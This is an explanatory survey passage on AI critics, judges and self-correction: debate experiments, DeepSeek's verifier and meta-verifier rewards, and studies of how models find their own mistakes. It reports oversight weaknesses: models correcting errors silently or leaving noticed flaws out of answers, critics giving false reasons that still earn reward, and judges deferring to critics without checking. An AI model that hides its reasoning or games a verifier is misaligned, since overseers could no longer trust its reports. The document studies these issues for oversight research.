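Elasky and colleagues based their main comparison on a different measure, because a judge who approves everything can look accurate when most answers are right. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and then averaged the two results to get *macro-F1*. If 70 out of 100 answers are right and a judge approves them all, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is only 41%, because it scores zero on the wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairs. In the last two it made no significant difference.

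Most of the improvement in those three pairs came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Wrong approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers. The Gemini judge approved 22 wrong solutions when given only the defence and 10 when also given the critique. Rejections of correct answers changed by less than three points. The type of error matters if a developer uses the verdicts for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

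On the programming problems, adding a second consultant with its own answer and defence did not close the gap, so the benefit did not come from giving the judge more to read. In 94% to 99% of cases, a judge who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as one who read the whole exchange. A developer could therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals, at least when the aim is to label an answer. The experiment didn't test whether rebuttals are useful for training the debaters.

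### The two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues' first condition is that the critic outperforms a judge who sees only the answer. In the first three rows of the table, the critic made far fewer errors than such a judge. The smaller Qwen critic made almost as many errors as its judge, and the gpt-oss critic made more.

A more capable judge therefore gains less from a critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, the critic's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 3.3. The judge's score with a critic barely changed, but its score under consultancy rose from 69% to 81%.

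To test the second condition, that the judge checks the critic's claim, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' explanations and record whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. In the three successful pairs, judges with a critic had done so in at least 91% of correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge's rate of checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the smaller Qwen judge's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking, much as some of Warren and colleagues' participants relied on an explanation instead of reading.

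No person confirmed Claude's labels. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so five pairs cannot show whether either condition alone is enough.

In the successful pairs, judges with a critic were wrong about as often as the critic, as they would be if they had just copied its verdict. The Gemini judge made one error fewer than its critic and the Opus judge three fewer, out of about 120 puzzles each. A judge that checked well should do better than its critic by rejecting the critic's bad objections. So the evidence that these judges verified the critic's claims comes almost entirely from their written explanations. In contrast, the gpt-oss judge rarely showed any checking, yet its error rate hardly changed when it was paired with a critic worse than itself.

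A better test would give judges critiques that are known to be wrong. The closest test so far is a comparison in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), based on only nine clauses, where AI reviewers had to notice that a clause in a document had been replaced by a newer one. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, caught 41% of these faults when it had no register of clauses, and 7% when a damaged register listed the old clause as still in force. A Gemma model caught 32% without a register and 31% with the damaged one. The researchers do not count this as evidence for or against deference, but it suggests that models may differ greatly in how readily they accept a false assurance.

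### What a judge can check

In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, a good critique changed what the judge did. The program has to build a tree, a branching network of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. A branch's size is the number of points in it, including the one where it starts. The answerer's program rejected totals below n, but the minimum is 2n − 1. With three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program accepted a total of 3.

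Without a critic, the judge tried the problem's examples and one trivial case, and approved the program. The critic then pointed out the faulty lower bound. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried a three-point case that neither side had tested, and rejected the program.

A judge can even use an objection that the critic has dropped. In one puzzle, the answerer claimed that the output was made of four copies of the input, some of them mirrored. A judge who heard only this defence compared the rows that the answerer had pointed to and approved a grid with 165 wrong cells. The judge did not test the claim against one of the puzzle's examples that contradicted it. When a critic was included, it objected to the duplicated input but later dropped the point. The judge went back to the objection, found that the input appeared only once in each of the five examples, and rejected the answer.

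Other judges ignored a decisive objection. On a different programming problem, the program should have printed 1 for n = 0 but printed 4. The critic named this case but wrongly said that the program would print 0. Running the program with n = 0 would have exposed both the critic's mistake and the bug. Instead, the gpt-oss judge wrote a table of results that included a special rule for n = 0, which the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

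These cases suggest that a critique is easier to check when it includes a location, a counterexample or a quotation. A *location*, such as a line number, saves the judge from searching, but the judge still has to decide whether the line is wrong. A *counterexample* gives an input and the result that should follow, so anyone who can run the program can find out whether the critique is right. For facts and summaries, a *quotation* lets the judge compare the answer with the source's own words. The `/safedir_old` objection gave both a location and a counterexample.

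Software can do part of this checking before the judge sees the critique. A program restricted Google DeepMind's assistant to quoting text that appeared word for word in its search results. This prevents invented quotations, but a real quotation can still be irrelevant or omit important context.

Without such a check, a critique can be detailed but false. One critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment traced a correct program step by step and concluded that it printed −1 instead of 3. The critic had skipped a line that lowers a counter, and it repeated the same trace when the answerer pointed this out. Another critic rejected a correct grid because it misread a 6 as a 7. Judges could have settled that dispute in seconds by comparing the critique with the grid. But they couldn't run the program, so they could check the trace only by working through the code themselves.

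Telling a judge to check harder does not reliably help. The original instructions told judges to distrust the answerer's defence and trace the program themselves. One Qwen judge responded by inventing a bug in a correct program that the critic had also approved, overlooking the line that prevented the bug. With simpler instructions, the same judge's macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 69% to 77%, which halved the critic's apparent advantage. But the same change made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

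Even a test that anyone can run may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues had AI reviewers examine BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the reviewers flagged problems in 57% of them. One task is to produce a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test accepted only nine. If a critic predicted that a ten-day answer would fail, running the test would confirm the prediction even though the program was correct.

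## Do critics keep pace with the models they criticise?

If the mistakes in models' answers become subtler faster than critics improve, critics will catch a shrinking share of them. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured both trends in five language models of increasing ability, each trained to write summaries and to criticise them.

More than 30% of the strongest model's summaries had no flaw that labellers could find, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. Even when labellers could find a flaw, critics described one less often if a stronger model had written the summary. Yet when each model criticised its own summaries, the stronger models wrote helpful critiques more often, because their skill as critics had grown faster than the difficulty of finding flaws in their work.

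Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always hold. The pattern was less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding large numbers, and they did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning, which they had not used. Labellers decided which summaries were flawed and which critiques were helpful, so the measurement would not show whether stronger models made more mistakes that both labellers and critics overlooked.

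In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by using questions with known answers. They had 15 models answer about 4,400 questions and judge each other's solutions. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the critics showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

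These catch rates can cancel out the benefit of a better answerer. Suppose a weak model gets 500 of 1,000 problems wrong and the critic catches 68% of the errors, so 160 get through. A strong model gets only 200 wrong, but the critic catches 17% of them, so 166 get through.

Switching to a better critic did not always help. When Zhou and colleagues used critics to filter strong models' mathematics solutions, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of correct solutions by more than about ten percentage points. One cause was that critics often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On hard problems, 39% of the critics' rejections of correct solutions involved a mistake in their own solution. A critic that works this way gains little from the fact that checking is easier than solving. Today's critics are far more capable, so this mechanism is more likely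 to apply to them than the percentages are.

### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues called the difference between these abilities the *discrimination-critique gap*, and measured it by having a model write two answers to each question and choosing one in three ways:

- To measure generation, they took an answer at random.
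- To measure discrimination, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw.
- To measure critique, they had the model criticise both answers, and a person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was. They took the answer with the less damaging critique.

For example, suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its two attempts at each question are independent. Both are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and exactly one is right the remaining 48%. Choosing between the attempts at random gives 60% accuracy, and choosing perfectly gives 84%. If the model's ratings pick the right answer in 80% of the mixed pairs, accuracy is 36 + 0.8 × 48, or about 74%. If its critiques lead to the right answer in 65% of those pairs, accuracy is about 67%. The difference of about seven percentage points is the discrimination-critique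 gap.

On summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same as models became more capable. It was also positive on the logical formulas, but negative on addition and a multiple-choice reading test. The negative results probably reflect the method, since a critic could guess that the sixth digit of a sum should be 4, and a program would discard the critique if the guess was wrong. The person who checked critiques of summaries gave the critic similar help, so the gap there may be larger than measured. Showing that person eight critiques of each summary improved the choices, but these still seemed to fall short of the model's own ratings.

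Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques. This knowledge does not have to be about a particular flaw. They point out that a model might recognise the style of a labeller who often writes poor summaries, and mark a summary down without finding anything wrong with it.

Recent models show a similar gap when they check mathematical proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral exams. Experts decided whether each proof was valid and located any errors. Critics then judged the same proofs, and another model compared the critics' reasons with the experts' notes.

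| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Across the 11 critics in the study, requiring sound reasons lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 points. For about a quarter of the proofs it correctly rejected, GPT-5.5 gave reasons that did not match the experts' closely enough. In those cases, it may have missed the real flaw rather than detected it and failed to describe it. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error, and a critic that strict will reject some flawed proofs for bad reasons too.

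On a subset of doctoral-level problems, models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the better provers also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, so they were not clearly better critics overall. All the critics judged the same proofs, so the test does not show whether a model can still catch its own mistakes as they become subtler. Kong and colleagues chose proofs that an earlier critic had found hard to judge, so these critics would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

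### Mistakes that models correct silently

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can respond to a mistake without mentioning it. The researchers put false arithmetic, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into models' written reasoning on school mathematics problems and let the models continue. In one case, the reasoning carried the mistake through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

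Three models based on DeepSeek R1 corrected the mistake silently in 55% to 78% of cases and openly in fewer than 6%. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected it openly in 43% of cases and silently in 20%. Silent corrections also occurred on new, unpublished problems, so the models were not simply remembering answers from their training data. The silent corrections persisted when the researchers hid the question before the model gave its final answer, so solving the problem afresh does not fully explain them.

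The researchers also looked for a trace of the correction in the models' *activations*, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations during answers that followed corrupted reasoning, subtracted the average for answers that followed sound reasoning, and called the difference *v* the "critique vector". They then had the models look for errors in other solutions while changing each activation *h* to

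h + αv.

With α = 1, the models detected about 5% more of the errors in a set of mathematics solutions marked by people. With negative values of α, they detected fewer. So whatever produces the silent corrections also seems to play some part in open criticism. The effect is small, though, and for Qwen3-4B the change also led to more false alarms.

These experiments show that a model's written reasoning can omit a correction that affects its answer, but they do not show that models silently notice their own mistakes. Without inserted errors, at most 1.9% of responses had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. That figure came from the smallest R1 model, whose reasoning on the school problems was wrong in 17.5% of responses, so it recovered from only about one in nine of its natural mistakes. This is unsurprising, because a mistake that survives in a model's reasoning is usually one the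 model failed to notice, whereas few models would make an inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 unprompted.

Sometimes a model's reasoning mentions a flaw in the question but its final answer leaves it out. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek R1 was asked a word problem containing two conflicting amounts of yarn. The model discussed the conflict in its reasoning, chose an interpretation and answered without telling the user.

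*RPCBench* (2026) measured how often models notice a false assumption in a request for recommendations but don't mention it in their answer. Seven reasoning models identified the false assumption in their reasoning in about 24,600 responses, and 26.9% of these didn't mention it in the final answer. The share ranged from 12% to 73% depending on the kind of error. The models were asked to answer the request, and might have reported more problems if asked for a critique. A developer could recover many of these unreported objections by reading the reasoning, which is impossible when a model corrects an error without writing about it.

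### Training a critic without an answer key

Developers can train a model to solve equations by comparing its results with known answers. A proof has no single result to compare, and its conclusion can be correct even when its steps are faulty. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic for proofs, called a verifier.

They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a mostly sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier had to list a proof's problems and then predict its score. If the experts' score was s and the verifier predicted s′, its reward was

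R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

multiplied by a format reward, R_format, which was 1 if the response had the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding a verifier only for predicting the right score leaves a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its fourth step divides by zero. A verifier that misses this error, invents one in the second step and predicts 0 still gets the full reward. Training on the score alone can therefore produce a critic that scores proofs correctly but gives false reasons for its scores.

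To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the verifier's critiques and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict these ratings. It checks whether each reported problem exists and whether the problems justify the score. The verifier's reward became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating from 0 to 1. The verifier that invented the problem in the second step now gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

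The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. However, the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise could come from critiques that get higher ratings without being more accurate. Mathematicians' ratings of the same critiques would have been a stronger test.

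The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 also mainly reflects fewer false alarms and is weak evidence of better recall. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept a critique that reports no problems, even if the proof has obvious errors. R_score penalizes the verifier for missing those errors, since calling a worthless proof perfect earns 1 − |1 − 0| = 0.

Kong and colleagues later compared the two kinds of reward on a different model. The trained critic rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when they rewarded only correct verdicts, and 72.1% when they also rewarded sound reasons, with almost no change in how many valid proofs it accepted. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a few proofs at most, but it suggests that training critics to give sound reasons can improve their verdicts too.

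### Rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, the generator. At first the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore required it to follow each proof with a critique and a score of its own, and rewarded both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z).

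R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, which is R_score × R_meta, as before, except that R_score now compares the generator's score with the verifier's. If the format is correct, the rewards work out as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores it 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 0.5 and describes the real problems | 0.62 |
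| 0.5 | Scores it 1 and reports no problems | 0.50 |
| 0 | Scores it 0 and describes the real problems | 0.24 |
| 0 | Scores it 1 and reports no problems | 0.00 |

The generator earns more reward for reporting an error that the verifier finds than for calling the proof correct, and more still for fixing the error. This encourages it to look for flaws before it submits a proof. But the reward depends on the verifier's judgement, not on whether the proof is correct. If the verifier misses an error, the generator gets the full reward for calling the proof correct, and would lose part of that reward by reporting the error.

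To keep up with the generator, the verifier needs training examples of the generator's newest mistakes, and mathematicians take longer to label these as they become subtler. Shao and colleagues replaced this labelling with repeated checks. The verifier examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported problem several times and decides by majority whether it is real. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If none of the reported problems is upheld, the proof gets a score of 1. Other proofs go to an expert or are discarded.

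Repeating a check helps when a verifier notices an error only occasionally. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 checks have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.9⁶⁴). Repetition also multiplies false alarms, which is why the meta-verifier matters. If each check has an independent 5% chance of inventing a problem, a perfect proof has less than a 4% chance of passing all 64 without an objection. Repetition doesn't help with errors that the verifier cannot recognise at all.

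In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figures. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the need for experts, by combining human audits with labels on which several models agree.

The best evidence for DeepSeek's method comes from mathematicians' grades of the finished system's proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the top human score was 90. For each problem, it wrote and revised many proofs and checked each one 64 times. The proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and when it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.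 On competition problems, at least, the critic seems to have kept up well enough to guide a very strong answerer.

### Can a weaker critic help a stronger model?

DeepSeek's verifier and generator were about equally capable. If a weaker critic could also help, people might be able to supervise models more capable than any critic they trust. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker one criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it.

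The benefit varied widely. With a critic about a quarter of its size, Phi-4 went from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B went from 43 correct answers to 45 with a critic that could solve only 24 of them on its own.

Giving a model a second attempt might improve its answers even if the critique is useless. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, but they did test the effect of good and bad critiques. They let Phi-4 try each question 16 times and counted it as solved if any final answer was right. They then repeated the revisions using a single critique for all 16 answers:

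| Critique that Phi-4 received | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A separate critique of each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, where available | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One chosen at random | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where available | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On IFEval, about ten of the 13 points of improvement remained even with harmful critiques, so most of the gain probably came from simply revising the answer. On the science questions, harmful critiques removed the whole benefit. The researchers needed the correct answers to sort the critiques, so a user without those answers can't use these results to decide which critiques to trust.

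Other comparisons of revision with and without a critique give mixed results. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques helped their largest models revise summaries only when they selected the best of several critiques. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) reports a benefit on all five benchmarks, even with a critic of only 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A critic more than 50 times larger was only slightly more useful. The revising model mattered more, since a small one could introduce new errors even when given a correct critique.

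A better critique can even be less useful to a weak reviser. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives an example in which a small model had to revise a martial-arts story. The larger critic's comments were rated higher for quality, but the model followed the smaller critic's advice much more closely. The smaller critic had suggested limited changes, such as adding a rival. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common the problem is.

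Jin and colleagues also used weak critiques for training. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, then trained the strong model to respond as if it had read such a critique. Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a different model's score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell back to 39.3% by the tenth. The procedure needs an answer key to select the critiques, so it does not yet show how a weak critic could train a model on questions that nobody can mark.

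A critique that helps a strong model revise may also be of little use to a judge. "Check the boundary cases" can lead a strong model to its own mistake, but gives a judge no reason to reject the answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which every critique needs a *witness*, such as a counterexample or failing test. The critique is valid if

Check_V(w; q, a, B) = UPHELD,

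which means that the judge V, after examining the witness w with a limited budget B, upholds the objection to answer a to question q. Under this standard, a critic can also object that an answer omits steps and is too obscure to check within the budget. A weak critic may be able to make that objection when it cannot find the error itself.

### Proofs at the edge of research

Research mathematics is a harder test of critics because there may be no known proof to compare with and few people who can judge a new one. Mathematicians who worked with models in late 2025 did much of the checking themselves. In one collaboration described in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), ChatGPT produced many arguments, about 80% of them wrong. In another, GPT-5 skipped details that sometimes took days to fill in.

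In February 2026, the First Proof project released ten research questions that experts had solved but not yet published. According to *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), many of the AI models' solutions were unsatisfying or defective. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used proofs from this project to compare two kinds of critic. A critic that judged a whole proof at once consistently failed to locate subtle errors, which Sun attributes to plausible statements elsewhere in the proof. A critic that had to check each step separately, keep track of what the proof had established so far, and use theorems only from permitted sources did better. The test set was small and deliberately difficult, so it cannot show how reliable either critic would be on new research.

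*ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open problems, is designed to keep a critic from being persuaded over a long exchange. One critic reviews each revision of the proof. When it accepts the proof, a new critic audits it without seeing the earlier discussion or the author's reasoning.

By autumn 2026, models were producing research results faster than experts could easily check them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave a model 200 randomly chosen conjectures, and in three passes it proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. An AI reviewer approved 80% to 85% of the results from the first two passes and all 17 from the third. The third pass covered conjectures the model had twice failed to settle, so one might expect its results to be the least reliable. The perfect approval rate could mean that the model had become more careful, or that its remaining mistakes were too subtle for the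 reviewer. Someone would have to check the approved results independently to find out which.

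## Can a model find its own mistakes?

Using the answerer as its own critic is convenient, because it needs no second model and already has the task in front of it. But people use the term self-critique for three different procedures, and the evidence for each is different. Take ChatGPT's file-access function:

- *Revision without new information*: the user asks ChatGPT to check the function and rewrite it if necessary. ChatGPT has only what it had when it wrote the code. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction*.
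- *Revision with tests or sources*: someone runs the function on a file in `/safedir_old` and gives ChatGPT the result, which is evidence that the code is unsafe.
- *Review in a fresh conversation*: the user pastes the function into a new chat and asks for faults. ChatGPT gets no new evidence, but it no longer sees the conversation in which it wrote the code.

### Rewriting an answer without new information

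In an early study, Saunders and colleagues had models rewrite summaries either directly or after reading a critique the model had written. Larger models improved their summaries both ways, while small ones improved them little or not at all. Using a critique worked better than rewriting directly only when the model chose the best of several critiques.

That procedure gives the model extra attempts, which also improve direct rewriting. When the model rewrote a summary eight times without a critique and kept the version it rated least likely to contain a flaw, the result seemed at least as good and possibly better. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recognising a better summary, which a model can do even if it can't describe the flaws in the old one.

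Anthropic has used self-critique to create training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. The model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and it rewrites the reply to advise against it.

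The model went through this cycle four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 principles picked at random. A reward model trained on human judgements scored the replies as less harmful but also less helpful after each revision.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, so they could be useless to a judge even when the revised answer was better. Small models gave more harmless replies when they wrote a critique before revising, but large models did about equally well without one. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, though that benefit is doubtful if the critiques are inaccurate.

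The instruction in the wifi example also told the model what kind of fault to look for, but a model that has made a calculation error gets no such hint. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options often sounded relevant, and the request for a review may have led the model to choose one of them.

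Huang and colleagues found problems with how several earlier papers had measured gains from self-correction. In some experiments, researchers had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, but the model revised only its wrong answers, so it had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

In another case, the review prompt explained the task better than the original prompt had. On a task that involved writing text using a given list of concepts, self-correction seemed to raise the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

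An answer key is unrealistic outside an experiment, but a failing test provides some of the same information. It shows that a particular answer needs changing, so the model does not have to judge whether its first attempt was correct.

### When a second attempt helps

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a simple formula for the effect of revision. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

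(1 − A) × r − A × h.

Suppose that revision corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, it gains 12 points and loses three, for a net gain of nine. If it starts at 95%, it gains 1.5 points and loses 4.75, so it ends up less accurate. At these rates, revision stops helping once the model's accuracy exceeds about 86%. A more accurate model therefore needs to be much more careful about changing its answers.

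Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights. Revision lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a short passage for 20 of the 28 models with results. It did the same for 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. These counts are only a rough guide because prompts and scoring rules varied between models.

A model's score can also rise sharply even when revision spoils many correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on the mathematics problems, although 19% of the answers it had first got right became wrong. The starting score is low for school mathematics, so the second attempt may have helped partly by making up for a poor first prompt, as in the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised.

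The wording of the request matters too. Zhang compared five prompts on the yes-or-no questions, using the same first answers each time. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. Prompts that pushed harder for a changed answer led models to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Revision works much better when a model can easily check the result. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logical formulas like those Saunders and colleagues used, where a reader can check each clause separately. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for example, rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and none of its right answers became wrong.

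Checking is much harder on expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of only 1.3 percentage points. Stav and colleagues also found that, on another benchmark, models gained more on sub-tasks whose answers were easier to check.

These results fit the view that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, but they don't isolate the effect of criticism. The baseline was a single first answer, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. Huang and colleagues had found that the amount of computation matters. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated school mathematics problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

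Finding the error seems to be the harder part of self-correction. Zhang cites an experiment by Gladys Tyen and colleagues in which models were poor at locating reasoning errors but could correct them when given their location. A critic that identifies the faulty line may therefore help the answerer as well as the judge.

### Models that check as they reason

The models in the 2023 experiments answered first and reviewed their work only when asked. Models that write a long chain of thought often recheck a result on their own, with phrases such as "Wait" or "let me check".

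Most of this re-examination leaves the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find each possible answer in the reasoning, then checked whether it differed from the one before. More than 90% of re-examinations kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

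This doesn't show that reasoning models rarely correct themselves. Kang and colleagues counted corrections only after a model first reached an answer, so they left out any mistakes it had already noticed and fixed. A gain of three points can also be worthwhile. If 75% of a model's first answers are right, that gain eliminates about an eighth of the errors.

Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that stopped either after the first possible answer or after the sixth. Training on the longer solutions, which contained more re-examination, raised final accuracy by about four points, almost entirely because the models' first answers were right more often. A model can therefore benefit from examples of checking without getting much better at correcting its own answers.

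More direct training may help with that. Shao and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek's proof writer for admitting its errors, then let it revise each proof using its own critiques until it gave the proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. The proofs improved substantially as the model was allowed more attempts. When it made 32 separate attempts at each problem, the proofs it rated highest were also much better than average.

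DeepSeek's verifier scored this test, so an error that both it and the proof writer missed would have looked like a success. Experts graded the competition proofs, which avoids this weakness, but those proofs came from a procedure that used much more compute.

### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct its own error because it cannot recognise the error, or because it does not question what it has already written. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model has to continue a reply that the experimenter has started with "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply.

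Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message).

Accuracy here is how often the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. A blind spot of zero would mean the location of the error made no difference to accuracy, and 100% would mean the model never recovered from an error in its own reply.

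For 14 openly available models that had not been trained to reason at length, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply before letting it continue. Average accuracy changed as follows:

| Type of problem | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
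| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. However, every reply in this test contained an error. A developer who added "Wait" to every answer would also prompt the model to reconsider correct answers, and Zhang's results show how harmful that can be.

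Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. In several widely used collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no phrase such as "Wait" or "However", because people prefer to write and read polished answers. Examples generated by reasoning models typically contain dozens of these phrases.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The model then solved 36.3% of school problems despite an error in its own reply, up from 1.9%. Its accuracy when the error was in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so a small part of the reduction in its blind spot came from getting worse at correcting users' errors.

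Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On both sets of mathematics problems, one version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's reasoning did slightly better with errors in its own reply than with errors in the user's message, though it did worse on the trivial questions. So a model can read its own work without having the blind spot.

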